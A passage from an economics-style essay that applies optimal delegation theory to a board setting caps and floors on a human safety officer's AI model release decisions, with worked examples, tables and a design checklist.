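The cap falls slowly at first as k rises. A board that thinks an excess of 0.2 is twice as bad as an equal shortfall (k of about 5) still leaves the officer free in half of all states. She loses the rest of her discretion between k = 5 and k = 12.7. Beyond that, the best cap limits her in every state, so it is a fixed rule and the board makes no use of her knowledge of the tests.

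All of this assumes that the directors have counted what the public loses while it waits. To account for people harmed by delay, the board could add a penalty v for each unit of access withheld, which goes on the shortfall side of the rule. With k = 10, setting v = 10 raises the best cap from 0.46 to 0.73, and v = 16 returns it to 0.80, the same as under quadratic loss. So a director who wants a looser cap can accept that going too far is dangerous and argue that delay is more harmful than his colleagues think, and they can ask him for evidence.

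### An officer who leans towards caution

If the officer instead always wants 0.2 less than the right level, she would like to go below 0 in the lowest states, perhaps by shutting the model down. The board then needs a floor, f, to stop her from withholding too much, but it doesn't need a cap, because she never goes too far.

The rule for the floor mirrors the rule for the cap. The largest excess the floor can cause should be as bad as the shortfall she chooses when she is free, so L(f) = L(−b). With k = 10, her usual shortfall of 0.2 produces a loss of 1.14, and an excess of only 0.12 is just as bad. The floor therefore drops from 0.20 to 0.12, and she chooses freely in 68 per cent of states instead of 60.

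A floor corrects a cautious officer by pushing her upwards, but when the right level is very low, it pushes her above that level. This is more dangerous when the loss is steeper, so the board interferes less by lowering the floor. Even with an extremely steep loss, the best floor only falls towards 0, and her discretion approaches a limit of 80 per cent.

The two officers are equally far from the board's view and equally well informed, so under quadratic loss the board would be indifferent between them. The next table gives the expected losses for each arrangement, which are comparable only within a column.

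| Arrangement | Expected loss, k = 5 | Expected loss, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer leaning towards risk, free choice | 0.72 | 4.39 |
| The same officer with the best cap | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| Best fixed rule, no officer | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| Officer leaning towards caution, free choice | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| The same officer with the best floor | 0.28 | 0.90 |

At k = 5, an uncapped officer who leans towards risk is still better than no officer, but from about k = 6.6 she is worse. At k = 10, the best fixed level is 0.23, and always using that level is much better than letting her choose freely. With the best possible cap, she does only about a tenth better than the fixed level.

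The cautious officer with no limits does better than the risk-leaning officer with the best cap. At k = 10, the board could set no limits on an officer who leans towards caution by 0.33 and lose no more than it would with the risk-leaning officer at her best cap. This is a reason to consider the choice of officer before working on the rules. But it depends on delay causing fairly small losses. With v = 16, the loss under the uncapped cautious officer is 4.34, only slightly less than under the uncapped risk-leaning one.

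### The cap when harm is sudden

Now put a cliff at a margin of 0.1, so that any larger excess adds D to the squared error. An officer who leans towards risk by 0.2 goes over the edge every time she is free, so her usual excess costs the board 0.04 + D. A shortfall s costs only s². Setting the two equal gives the best cap:

c = 1 − √(D + 0.04).

| Extra loss D | Best cap | Discretion | Chance of going over the edge | Expected loss with best cap | Expected loss, free choice |
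|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 60% | no edge | 0.029 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 43% | 53% | 0.090 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 22% | 32% | 0.172 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0% | 10% | 0.233 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0.243 | 0.84 or more |

When D reaches 0.6, this officer has no discretion left. For comparison, the largest loss from squared error in the running example is 1, when the company keeps a model internal that everyone should have had. So the disaster doesn't have to be much larger than the ordinary losses for the board to take the decision away from her entirely.

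When D is above 0.6, the formula no longer applies because the cap binds in every state, and the best single level is (1 − D)/2. This level falls to 0.1 when D reaches 0.8. Increasing D further makes no difference, because a level of 0.1 can never be more than 0.1 too high. A very large D therefore doesn't push the level below 0.1 if the board knows exactly where the edge is. If the board doesn't know the margin, a very large D pushes the fixed level towards 0.

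The cap works poorly here. With D = 0.1, it leaves the officer free to choose in 43 per cent of states, and she exceeds the safe limit in all of them. The cap helps only in the higher states. Whether a different kind of list could do better is a separate question.

If the officer's lean is 0.09, just under the margin, she never goes over the edge, because her lean is too small to take her there and a binding cap only holds her back further. The board's loss from her usual excess is 0.0081 whatever D is. The best cap is 0.91, as if there were no cliff, and she is free in 82 per cent of states. If D is 0.6 and her lean is 0.11, the best cap is 0.22 and she is free in 11 per cent of states. Two officers whose leans differ by 0.02, a gap an interview is unlikely to detect, can therefore need very different caps.

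That only works if she sees the state exactly. Suppose her lean is 0.08 but her reading of the tests can be wrong by up to 0.05 either way, with every error equally likely. She then goes over the edge whenever she overestimates the right level by more than 0.02, which is 30 per cent of the time. D therefore matters again, even though her lean is smaller than the margin. A company that wants to rely on an officer's good intentions near a cliff also has to know how accurate her tests are.

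The limit is much easier to set for the cautious officer with a lean of 0.2. Under quadratic loss her floor was 0.2, but a floor above 0.1 would now sometimes force her past the edge. Once D is more than 0.03, the best floor is 0.1. She then chooses freely in 70 per cent of states, and the board's expected loss is 0.031 however large D becomes.

### Establishing the direction of the lean first

In each of these examples, the same asymmetry in costs reduces one officer's discretion and increases the other's. The general rule "give less discretion when the stakes are high" is therefore wrong for about half of the officers a board might have. If an officer is too cautious, higher stakes are usually a reason to overrule her less often.

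Getting the direction wrong is also more harmful than getting the size wrong. At k = 10, suppose the board believes that the officer leans towards caution and gives her the floor of 0.12 and no cap, when in fact she leans towards risk. The floor never binds, because she never wants less than 0.2, and the expected loss is 4.39 instead of the 2.40 it would be with the right cap. If the board makes the opposite mistake and caps a cautious officer at 0.46, the expected loss is 1.68 instead of 0.90. The first mistake adds 1.99 to the expected loss, about two and a half times the 0.78 that the second adds.

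It isn't always obvious whether an official leans toward too much caution or too much risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the usual argument that staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, have reason to be too cautious. If the agency approves a drug that harms people, everyone can see who made the mistake, but the people hurt by a delay in approving a helpful drug are spread out and mostly don't know that anything was withheld from them. Staff therefore face considerable career risk from being too bold and little from being too cautious. But the paper also cites work showing that officials have an incentive to build relationships with firms that may later employ them, and it concludes that staff are sometimes too cautious and sometimes too aggressive.

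The safety officer might feel both pressures at once. A board could ask who would be angry with her after each kind of mistake, and how soon. It could also review past decisions to see whether later evidence about each model suggested that access had been too wide or too narrow. That review would be biased, because a release that went too far is easier to notice than one that was wrongly withheld.

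### A regulator who bans too much

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) uses a model to show what correcting an over-cautious decision-maker involves. In the model, a firm develops a product without knowing how much social harm it will do. The firm divides its resources between development and *responsible innovation*, the paper's term for investigating the product's harm before launch. If the firm finds nothing out, the product reaches the market with its harm unknown. The regulator can then try to ban it immediately as a precaution, or investigate first and still try to ban it if the investigation is inconclusive.

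The regulator in this model knows less than the safety officer, since he has to investigate to learn the state, but the model is relevant because he is too inclined to ban products. If V is the product's value to consumers, π the firm's profit and h the harm, society gains from the product whenever h is less than V + π. The regulator looks after consumers and ignores the profit, so without fines he wants a ban whenever h is more than V, a threshold that is too low by π. If V and π are both 1, a product with a harm of 1.5 gives society a net gain of 0.5, but he would ban it.

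Whoever designs the regulatory regime can set three limits on the regulator: the schedule of fines he may impose when there is proof of harm, his budget for investigations, and how easily he can ban a product without proof. The paper describes the third as the probability that a precautionary ban survives political and legal challenges. A fine goes from the firm to consumers, so it indirectly makes the regulator care about the firm's profit. In the example, a fine of at least 0.5 is enough to make him accept the product. But he can't impose a fine without proof, so fines don't solve the problem when the harm remains unknown.

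Which limits correct him depends on the expected harm.

- If it is small, meaning less than V, he allows an unproven product anyway, so it doesn't matter whether he has the power to ban one. The only thing to correct is his budget. He investigates too much, because he values the fines he might collect and ignores the profits that a ban would destroy.
- If it is moderate, between V and V + π, he would ban an unproven product that society should allow. The regime has to forbid precautionary bans, require large enough fines, and again restrict his budget.
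- If it is large, above V + π, a ban is the right decision when nobody knows the harm, so the regime should allow it with certainty. Fines should take the whole of the firm's profit. Without them he would investigate too little, since he ignores the profit that the firm would earn if he found the product safe enough to sell.

Forbidding precautionary bans is a floor, in the sense used for the safety officer. This floor is right only when expected harm is moderate. If expected harm is large, it would keep on the market a product that even a planner who counts profits in full would remove. So a regulator's leaning toward caution doesn't by itself justify taking away its power to ban.

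The correction also leads the firm to stop investigating its own product. Figueroa and colleagues prove that this happens under any regime that makes the regulator decide efficiently. When expected harm is small or moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so finding harm would only expose the firm to a fine. When expected harm is large, the firm could escape a ban by showing that its product is acceptable, but the fine would take everything it earned.

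The paper then works out the best compromise in a numerical example with V = 1 and π = 1. When expected harm is between 1.22 and 1.49, the firm would ideally spend between 34 and 40 per cent of its resources on investigating harm. But inducing it to do so would distort the regulator's decisions too much, so the best regime forbids precautionary bans, even though the firm then investigates nothing. When expected harm is 1.65, the best regime allows precautionary bans and keeps fines below the maximum, and the firm puts 38 per cent of its resources into investigation. Because 1.65 is below 2, the regulator is banning unproven products that society would be better off allowing. The designer tolerates this because the threat of a ban makes the firm test.

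This is a reason not to correct all of a regulator's excess caution when he depends on others for evidence. An AI developer that knows the regulator will let untested models through has less reason to test them. The particular numbers may not carry over to other cases, since they come from one family of harm distributions and one cost of investigation.

Two assumptions also limit how far the paper applies to catastrophic harm. First, it assumes that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates. This is wrong for a model whose weights the company has published, since people will already be running copies. Second, it treats the regulator as too cautious only by a standard that weighs a dollar of profit equally with a dollar of harm to consumers. Someone who gives more weight to harm would find less excess caution, or none. The paper also notes that lobbying could cancel the excess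 caution if firms' payments led the regulator to value their products more highly.

### If the board misjudges the steepness or the lean

The board has to estimate both k and b, and neither estimate will be very good. Under quadratic loss, poor estimates hardly mattered. If the board thinks the officer's lean is 0.15 when it is 0.2, it sets the cap at 0.85 instead of 0.80, and its expected loss rises by less than 2 per cent.

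With k = 10, the same mistake puts the cap at 0.71 instead of 0.46. The board's expected loss rises from 2.40 to 2.70, the same as under a fixed rule with no officer. If the board underestimates a lean near 0.2, the cap is too high by about 0.06 for every 0.01 of error, compared with 0.01 under quadratic loss. The board should give no discretion to an officer whose lean is above 0.23, whereas under quadratic loss it should give her some until her lean reaches 0.5.

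The directors could easily disagree about k. If some of them choose 5 and others 10, their caps are 0.70 and 0.46.

| True steepness | Cap the board sets | Expected loss | Loss with the best cap | Loss with the best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 (assumes quadratic loss) | 2.96 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.70 (assumes k = 5) | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 0.46 (assumes k = 10) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

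The most worrying mistake is in the first row, where a board that applies the textbook cap of 0.80 to a hazard with a steepness of 10 does worse than if it had ignored the officer and prescribed 0.23 every time. The other two rows don't support always choosing the tighter cap when in doubt. Setting the cap for k = 10 when the true value is 5 raises the expected loss by 25 per cent, while the opposite mistake raises it by 12 per cent. The tighter cap leaves the officer up to 0.54 short when a model is safe enough for wide access.

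Misjudging the officer's lean can do far more harm when there is a cliff. With D = 0.6 and a margin of 0.1, as before, a board that believes her lean is 0.09 sets the cap at 0.91. If her lean is actually 0.11, the expected loss is 0.50, more than twice the 0.23 under the right cap. The board could protect itself by treating every lean close to the margin as though it were above the margin. But this would also take most of the discretion away from officers who would never have gone over the cliff, and the board can't tell which ones they are.

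A cautious officer's limit is much less sensitive to her lean. With k = 10, misjudging her lean by 0.05 moves her best floor by only about 0.02. So the board needs a precise estimate of a delegate's lean if she leans towards risk, but can manage with a rough one if she leans towards caution.

Letting officers choose among different terms, in the hope that their choices reveal their biases, may not help. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that if the principal's loss curves sharply enough, the best policy is to give every delegate the same cap, however their biases are distributed. Bergemann and colleagues allow even the direction of an AI system's bias to be unknown, but they assume that errors of the same size are equally bad in either direction.

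## Testing whether a single limit is the best rule

The caps and floors worked out so far are the best of their kind, but a board can also leave gaps in the range of options it permits. For example, it could permit narrow access and wide access but forbid everything in between. Amador and Bagwell devised a test for whether any rule with gaps would do better than an unbroken range.

### What the test compares

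The delegate's payoff from action a in state θ is θa + B(a), where B can be any smooth, strictly concave function. The board's payoff, W(θ, a), can be any function that is smooth and concave in a. The states lie in a bounded range, every state in that range is possible, and the delegate's preferred action rises with the state. The delegate's preferred action can be above or below the board's, and the gap can change with the state.

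The safety officer's payoff fits this form. Multiplying her loss of (a − θ − b)² by −1/2 and dropping the terms that don't involve a gives θa + ba − a²/2. Multiplying the board's loss by −1/2 gives W = −(a − θ)²/2.

The test compares how sharply the two payoffs curve. For each state and action, it divides the second derivative of W with respect to a by the second derivative of B. The smallest value of this ratio is κ (kappa). In the running example both second derivatives are −1, so κ = 1. If the board's payoff is nearly linear in a anywhere, κ is close to 0.

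### The three conditions

Suppose the list runs from a floor to a cap. The floor binds in states below θ₁ and the cap binds in states above θ₂. Write F(θ) for the share of states below θ, f(θ) for the likelihood of states near θ, p(θ) for the delegate's preferred action, and W_a for the board's gain from a slightly higher action. Amador and Bagwell prove that no other list does better if three conditions hold:

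- **c1.** Between θ₁ and θ₂, the quantity κF(θ) − W_a(θ, p(θ)) f(θ) never falls as θ rises.
- **c2.** For every state θ above θ₂, κ(θ − θ₂) is at least as large as the average of W_a(θ′, cap) over all states θ′ above θ. The two sides are equal at θ₂.
- **c3.** For every state θ below θ₁, κ(θ − θ₁) is no larger than the average of W_a(θ′, floor) over all states θ′ below θ. The two sides are equal at θ₁.

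If the list has no cap, the simpler c2′ replaces c2 and requires the board to want at least as much as the delegate does in the highest state. If the list has no floor, c3′ replaces c3 and requires the board to want no more than the delegate does in the lowest state.

The equalities in c2 and c3 restate the rule from the last section, that the marginal loss averages zero where a limit binds. The other requirements are new. Condition c1 rules out gains from forbidding some choices within the range where the delegate is free, while c2 and c3 rule out gains from allowing an extra option beyond the cap or the floor.

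With a lean of 0.2 and equally likely states, W_a(θ, p(θ)) is always −0.2, so the quantity in c1 is θ + 0.2, which rises with θ. The lowest state meets c3′ because the officer wants more than the board there. Condition c2 requires the level she prefers in state θ to be at least as high as the average right level in the states above θ. At θ = 0.7, for example, she prefers 0.9, and the right level in the higher states averages 0.85. The condition holds from θ = 0.6 upwards, where the cap of 0.8 binds. The cap is therefore the best list of any shape.

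This reading of c2 works whenever the ratio of the two curvatures is the same everywhere. If the likelihood also changes smoothly, Amador and Bagwell show that a range that fails the conditions is not the best list. Otherwise, a range that fails them could still be the best list.

### Lopsided losses

The theorem covers lopsided losses as well as quadratic ones. In Amador and Bagwell's main application, a government knows how much political pressure its industries are exerting and chooses a tariff, and neither payoff is quadratic. They give a simpler test for cases like this, where the difference between the two payoffs depends only on the action. If the delegate leans upwards and the best cap leaves some freedom, that cap is the best list whenever κ is at least 1/2 and higher states are at least as likely as lower ones. In their simplest trade model, κ is 2/3.

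More curvature in the board's payoff makes an unbroken range easier to justify, because it raises κ. A hole in the range spreads out the delegate's choices, and this spread harms the board more when its losses curve more sharply. The curvature has to rise relative to the slope, however. Multiplying the board's loss by ten multiplies both sides of every condition by ten, so the same conditions hold as before.

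The steep one-sided loss is almost straight when the officer stops far short. With k = 10, its curvature is 739 at an excess of 0.2 but only 0.0045 at a shortfall of 1. Since κ is the smallest ratio, it is at most 0.0045 when the officer's own loss is quadratic. The cap of 0.46 from the last section then fails c2, so we can't use the theorem to show that the cap is the best rule.

If all states are equally likely and the officer's own loss is quadratic, a direct argument shows that the cap of 0.46 is the best list. As the opening section explained, a hole in the list then leaves her average excess at b but makes the excess vary. Variation around an unchanged average never helps a board whose loss curve bends upwards, so filling the hole never hurts, however lopsided the board's loss is. Adding an isolated option above the cap creates a hole near the top of the list, so it does no better than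 the cap alone.

### Who moves up and who moves down

When higher states are rarer, a narrow hole moves the officer down more often than up, as the opening section showed for quadratic losses. The same calculation works for other losses. Forbid a band of levels, δ on either side of a level she would sometimes choose. Write L for the board's loss as a function of the excess, and r = f′/f for the proportional rate at which the likelihood changes. Expanding L around b and averaging over the band gives the board's extra loss:

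(δ²/6) × [L″(b) + r L′(b)].

The first term is the harm from scatter, and the second is the gain or loss from the change in her average excess. The hole doesn't help as long as r ≥ −L″(b)/L′(b). This condition becomes r ≥ −1/b for quadratic loss, as given earlier for a constant lean, and r ≥ −k/(1 − e^(−kb)) for a board with the steep loss. Amador and Bagwell derive the general inequality in the same way, by removing a vanishing range of choices. The formulas for steep losses are an original application of their inequality.

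The calculation so far assumes that the officer takes the nearer edge of the band. If her own loss is as steep as the board's, she fears overshooting her preferred level more than falling short of it. She then takes the bottom edge at the midpoint of the band and switches to the top edge only when the state is about kδ²/6 higher. In the states between, her excess is b − δ instead of b + δ, which lowers the board's loss by about 2δL′(b) in each state. The bracket becomes L″(b) + (r − k)L′(b), and the condition tightens to r ≥ −k/(e^(kb) − 1).

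The next table gives the limits for b = 0.2 and k = 10. An officer who leans towards caution has the opposite problem, so a hole helps her only if the likelihood rises quickly with θ.

| Whose loss is steep | Lean towards risk: no hole helps if r is at least | Lean towards caution: no hole helps if r is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1/b = −5 | 1/b = 5 |
| The board's only | −k/(1 − e^(−kb)) = −11.6 | k/(e^(kb) − 1) = 1.6 |
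| Both | −k/(e^(kb) − 1) = −1.6 | k/(1 − e^(−kb)) = 11.6 |

For each 0.1 increase in θ, the likelihood falls by 69 per cent at a rate of −11.6, 39 per cent at −5 and 14 per cent at −1.6. So holes are less useful against a risk-leaning officer when only the board has a steep loss, and more useful when both do.

When both losses are steep, Amador and Bagwell's test is exact. The board can multiply its payoff in each state by e^(kθ) and divide the likelihood of that state by the same factor. This makes the ratio of curvatures constant without changing how the board ranks the lists. The cap of 0.46 passes the test when the states are equally likely, so it is the best list in this case too.

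Now suppose the likelihood falls at a rate of 3 (about 26 per cent with each 0.1 increase) between θ = 0 and θ = 0.2, and is constant above that. With k = 10 the best cap is still 0.46, because it binds only in states above 0.26, which are all equally likely. The board considers removing every level between 0.2 and 0.4, which would affect about a quarter of all models.

| Whose loss is steep | Board's average loss in the affected states, no hole | With the hole |
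|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0400 | 0.0413 |
| The board's only | 4.39 | 5.34 |
| Both | 4.39 | 4.24 |

The density passes the first two tests and fails the third, and the hole helps only in the third case. Even there, it lowers the board's expected loss over all states only from 2.53 to 2.50. If the board is wrong about the officer and she takes the nearer edge, the hole raises the loss to 2.78. A board would need good evidence about her attitude to overshooting before using the hole.

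For a hole to help when the lean is constant, the likelihood has to fall steeply and then level off or recover. If the likelihood in this example kept falling at a rate of 3 all the way to θ = 1, the best cap would leave the officer no freedom, so there would be no free range in which to put a hole. Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, proves a general version of this. When the lean is constant and both payoffs have the same curvature, an unbroken range (or a single level) is best for every log-concave density, meaning one whose proportional rate of change never rises, such as a bell curve or a steady decline. A board might expect a steep fall that then levels off if most new models merit narrow access and the rest are spread evenly over the wider levels.

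### When the loss jumps

A cliff violates the requirement that the board's payoff be concave. Past the edge, going further adds little to an already large loss, so spreading out the officer's choices can help by moving some of them back to the safe side.

Suppose the cliff from the last section has a margin of 0.1 and an extra loss D of 0.3, all states are equally likely, and the officer leans towards risk by 0.2. She picks the allowed level closest to the one she prefers. The best cap, 0.42, gives an expected loss of 0.172. A list with only two levels, 0.10 and 0.52, lowers this to 0.153. She picks 0.10 when θ is below 0.11, which never puts her over the edge. Otherwise she picks 0.52, which puts her over the edge when θ is below 0.42. The chance of disaster is about the same under both rules (31 per cent with the two-level list and 32 per cent with the cap), but the two-level list leaves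 smaller ordinary errors. With D = 0.6, a single fixed level is better than any pair, so the two-level list is useful only for moderate disasters.

This depends on knowing where the edge is. If the margin is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the board's expected loss curves upwards for any excess up to 0.4, so the earlier argument applies and a hole no more than 0.4 wide does harm.

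The theorem also assumes bounded states and a single decision, as the opening section noted.

### What replaces a single range

In *Generalized Delegation*, Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) extend the test to lists with holes, whether or not the payoffs are quadratic. They divide the states into stretches, in an arrangement they call "escalators-and-stairs". In some stretches the delegate takes the action he prefers, and in others every state leads to the same action. Where two steps meet, the delegate in the border state must be indifferent between them. Their theorem gives conditions under which such an arrangement is better than every other list, and the earlier test for an unbroken range is a special case.

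In one of their examples, a principal wants a nearly yes-or-no answer from a delegate who prefers compromises. All states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the delegate wants the action to equal the state. The principal wants 0 in low states and 1 in high states, and in the middle the action the principal wants climbs quickly from 0 to 1. If the climb runs from state 0.375 to state 0.625, the best list allows only actions below 0.07 and above 0.93. Compared with the principal, the delegate leans upwards in low states and downwards in high ones.

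The theorem can certify a hole between two steps only if the ratio of curvatures in the border state equals κ throughout the hole. A board with a steep loss and an officer with a quadratic one don't meet this condition, so the board would have to compare lists directly.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, reach similar results by studying a principal who controls what another person learns, such as a school that decides how finely to grade its students. They prove that this problem is equivalent to the delegation problem with the roles of states and actions exchanged. Forbidding the actions between two permitted ones corresponds to giving the same grade to everyone between two scores. The equivalence holds even if the principal's payoff isn't concave, as long as it has no jumps.

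The equivalence lets them read the shape of the list from a single curve. For quadratic losses, the curvature of that curve at each state is

(2 − s) f + (lean) f′,

where s is the number of units by which the right action rises when the delegate's preferred action rises by one, and the lean is positive towards risk.

- If the curve bends upwards throughout, an unbroken range is best.
- If it bends downwards throughout, the best list has at most two actions.
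- If it bends upwards and then downwards, the best list is a range plus at most one isolated higher action.
- If it bends downwards and then upwards, the isolated action is at the bottom.

With a constant lean, s is 1 and the formula gives the familiar r ≥ −1/b. With equally likely states, only s matters. If an officer moves access by less than half as much as the board would when the evidence changes, she should get at most two options. So a board needs to know whether its officer under-reacts to test results, as well as which way she leans on average.

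Some options, such as walking away, can't be removed from the delegate's list. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk study a regulator who caps the price of a monopolist with private knowledge of its costs. If the monopolist can stop selling, the best cap is higher than if the regulator could force it to sell at a loss. Lowering the cap a little moves prices slightly closer to costs, but it also makes the monopolist stop selling at some cost levels, which loses the whole benefit of the product. This result depends on the regulator valuing the product, since a regulator that worries only about harm might welcome the exit.

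### Several kinds of risk at once

A release decision usually has more than one part. The officer might decide both how many people get access and how many of the model's dangerous functions stay on. If she leans towards risk equally on both, the board can link the two decisions.

Suppose the right levels for the two parts are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The board requires that her two levels add up to 1 and lets her choose the split. Her lean is the same in both parts, so it doesn't affect the difference between the levels she wants, and she splits the total as the board would. The board's expected loss is 1/12 (0.083) however large her lean is, compared with 1/6 (0.167) for two fixed levels. For leans above 0.25, this rule also does better than a separate cap on each part.

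Kleiner shows that fixing the total is the best possible rule in this example when the lean is at least one half, where separate limits would leave no discretion. For smaller leans, the best set of permitted choices has a curved boundary and isn't convex. A cap on a weighted total is best only in some cases, and its weights must be proportional to the leans.

If the decision-maker is more biased on one part than on the other, the difference between the levels she sets is biased too. With biases of 0.4 on access and 0.1 on functions, a fixed total lets her set access 0.15 too high on average and functions 0.15 too low. A board that fears a steep loss from access should be wary of letting her allow more access in exchange for restraint elsewhere.

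Kleiner also finds that the principal should sometimes randomise. If the principal and delegate agree on a decision that matters little to the principal, making its outcome uncertain for the delegate can discourage overreaching on other decisions.

### Exceptions that cost something to invoke

Many real limits let an official exceed the cap after writing a long justification or waiting for an outside review. Economists call such a burden *money burning* when it hurts both the official and whoever set the limit.

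The burden can act as a filter, because the officer will accept it only when she wants a higher level badly enough. Amador and Bagwell extend their test to allow such burdens by replacing κ with 1 whenever κ is larger than 1. If the board's payoff bends no more sharply than the officer's, the conditions are the same as before, and a cap that passes them needs no exceptions. If the board's payoff bends more sharply, the conditions are tighter, so exceptions may help in more cases.

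They also consider burdens from which the principal loses less than the delegate, such as a payment that partly reaches the other side. In the running example, their conditions imply that exceptions are worth having only if the board loses less than half as much from the burden as the officer does.

For example, a rule could cap the officer at 0.65 but let her choose 0.9 under an exception that adds 0.1 to her loss, about as much as being 0.32 away from the level she prefers. She invokes the exception when θ is above 0.775. If the burden adds a tenth as much to the board's loss as to hers, the board's expected loss is 0.0246, compared with 0.0293 under the best plain cap. If it adds half as much, the board's expected loss is 0.0336, and the plain cap is better.

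A written case that the officer must defend before sceptical reviewers might meet the threshold. A compulsory six-month delay probably wouldn't, because the public would have to wait too. In the model, a justification is pure waste, so one that gives the board useful information is worth more than these figures suggest.

A gap in the list of permitted choices can serve the same purpose as the burden. Amador and Bagwell describe an earlier proposal for trade agreements in which a country may exceed its normal tariff limit only by jumping to a much higher tariff, with nothing allowed in between. The size of the jump discourages governments under ordinary pressure from exceeding the limit. Under the conditions of their theorem, however, this escape clause doesn't improve on the best simple cap.

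### A checklist for the board

1. Draw the board's loss against the excess. If it bends upwards everywhere, the test may apply. If it jumps at a point that the board can locate, compare a few lists directly, including some with only two levels.
2. Check that the states have a realistic upper limit and that the decision happens once.
3. Find out how the officer's preference moves with the evidence. If she shifts less than half as far as the board would, consider offering only two levels.
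4. Ask the officer to choose between two levels equally far above and below the one she prefers. Someone who always takes the lower one probably has a steep loss of her own.
5. Calculate the best cap, then look only at the states in which it leaves her free. Compare the steepest fall in likelihood there with the limit in the first table.
6. If the fall exceeds the limit, calculate what a hole would gain, and what it would lose if the answer to step 4 were wrong. Keep the unbroken range unless the gain is large enough to justify that risk.
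7. If the officer makes several related decisions and leans about equally on each, compare separate caps with a limit on the total.
8. Add a costly exception only if the burden falls mostly on the officer.

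## Allowing for extreme events and badly biased experts

Every limit worked out so far assumes that θ stays between 0 and 1 and that the board knows the officer's lean. Either assumption could be badly wrong. A new model might be far more dangerous than any before it, so the right level would be much lower than the board had imagined. Or the officer might lean much further towards risk than anyone suspected, or misread her tests. The possibility of a surprisingly dangerous model is a reason to give her more discretion, but the possibility that she is badly biased or mistaken is a reason to give her less.

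The worked figures are again original calculations for the running example. They use the steep one-sided loss with k = 10 unless another formula is given.

### Models far more dangerous than expected

Suppose θ can fall below 0. A negative level means more caution than keeping the model inside the company, such as shutting it down or deleting it. An officer who reads θ exactly but leans towards risk by 0.2 chooses a level 0.2 too high in every state, so the board loses 4.39 each time, however the states are distributed.

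A fixed rule has no such protection. The best fixed level when θ stays between 0 and 1 is 0.23, with an expected loss of 2.70. If θ turns out to be −1, that level is 1.23 too high and the loss is about 220,000. If θ is −2, the loss is about 4.8 billion. So a 1 in 100,000 chance that θ is −1 adds 2.2 to the expected loss, while a 1 in a billion chance that θ is −2 adds 4.8, even though it is ten thousand times less likely.

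The expected loss is finite only if the chance of such states keeps falling by a factor of more than about 22,000 (e^10) with each further unit below 0. Under a power law the chance falls much more slowly, so any fixed level has an infinite expected loss.

A floor has the same defect. For an officer who leans towards caution by 0.2, the best floor was 0.12, and it cut the board's expected loss from 1.14 to 0.90. A chance of about 1 in 300,000 that θ is −1 would cancel that reduction. If the board believes that dangers on this scale are more likely than that, it should drop the floor and let the officer be as cautious as she likes. Dropping the floor would raise the expected loss from her ordinary excess of caution by about 0.24.

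Extreme states can also be ones where the right action is far higher than usual. Access to an AI model can't go beyond releasing it to everyone, but emergency spending has no natural ceiling. With quadratic loss and a cap that starts to bind at state t, raising the cap helps as long as the states above t exceed t by more than the lean b on average. If the states have a thin tail, this average excess eventually falls to b, and the best cap is at that point. Under a power law with exponent α, the average excess is t/(α − 1), which grows with t. If α is 3, b is 0.2 and the states start at 0.5, the average excess is always at least 0.25, so raising the cap always helps and the best policy is to have no cap.

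Sublet (2022), in *Fiscal rules with discretion for an economic union*, finds a similar contrast for governments that tend to run excessive deficits and face shocks to their spending needs. If the shocks have a thin tail, the best rule is a spending cap with sanctions so strong that no government incurs them. If the tail is thick, the best rule allows more discretion than a cap could, and some governments do incur sanctions, which work like the costly exceptions in the last section. This rule also exempts spending below a threshold, which weakens discipline when spending is low but reduces sanctions when spending is high.

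### Officers far more biased than expected

In this example, θ again ranges from 0 to 1, but the board is unsure of the officer's lean. She has no lean with probability 0.95 and leans towards risk by 0.5 with probability 0.05, so her average lean is only 0.025.

If the board gives her full discretion, it loses nothing in the first case and e^5 − 6, or about 142, in the second. The expected loss is 0.05 × 142, or about 7.1, compared with 2.70 under the fixed rule. Under quadratic loss, full discretion does better, with an expected loss of 0.0125 compared with 0.0833 under the best fixed rule.

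A cap does much better than either. The earlier shortcut still applies, but the loss on the risky side now counts only with the probability that the officer is biased. The best cap turns out to be below 0.5, where it binds the biased officer in every state. Her largest excess is then the cap itself, which she reaches when θ is 0, so the condition is

0.05 × L(c) = L(−(1 − c)).

This gives a cap of 0.46 and an expected loss of 1.43. An unbiased officer can still choose freely in 46 per cent of states. The next table shows the results for other probabilities.

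| Chance that the officer leans by 0.5 | Loss, free choice | Best cap | Loss, best cap | Loss, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.42 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 2.70 |
| 5% | 7.12 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 2.70 |
| 20% | 28.5 | 0.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |

If the biased officer's lean is 5 instead of 0.5, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the officer is biased, the expected loss from free choice rises to more than 10^20. The best cap is still 0.46, and the expected loss under it is still 1.43, because the cap already limited the biased officer in every state and a larger lean doesn't change what she does. The board therefore needs only a rough estimate of how likely the officer is to be badly biased, not of how large her bias could be.

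Two shortcuts give poor caps. If the board treats the average lean of 0.025 as certain, it sets the cap at 0.97 and loses 4.02, which is worse than ignoring the officer. The board could instead plan for the worst lean. *Delegation without Priors* (2026), which studies principals who have no probabilities to work with, proves that a rule designed for the largest possible lean also protects against every smaller one. In the example, this gives a cap of 0.23 and an expected loss of 2.31. That cap is safe, but it takes away most of the freedom of an officer who is 95 per cent likely to deserve it. The board also cannot use this shortcut if the lean has no known upper limit.

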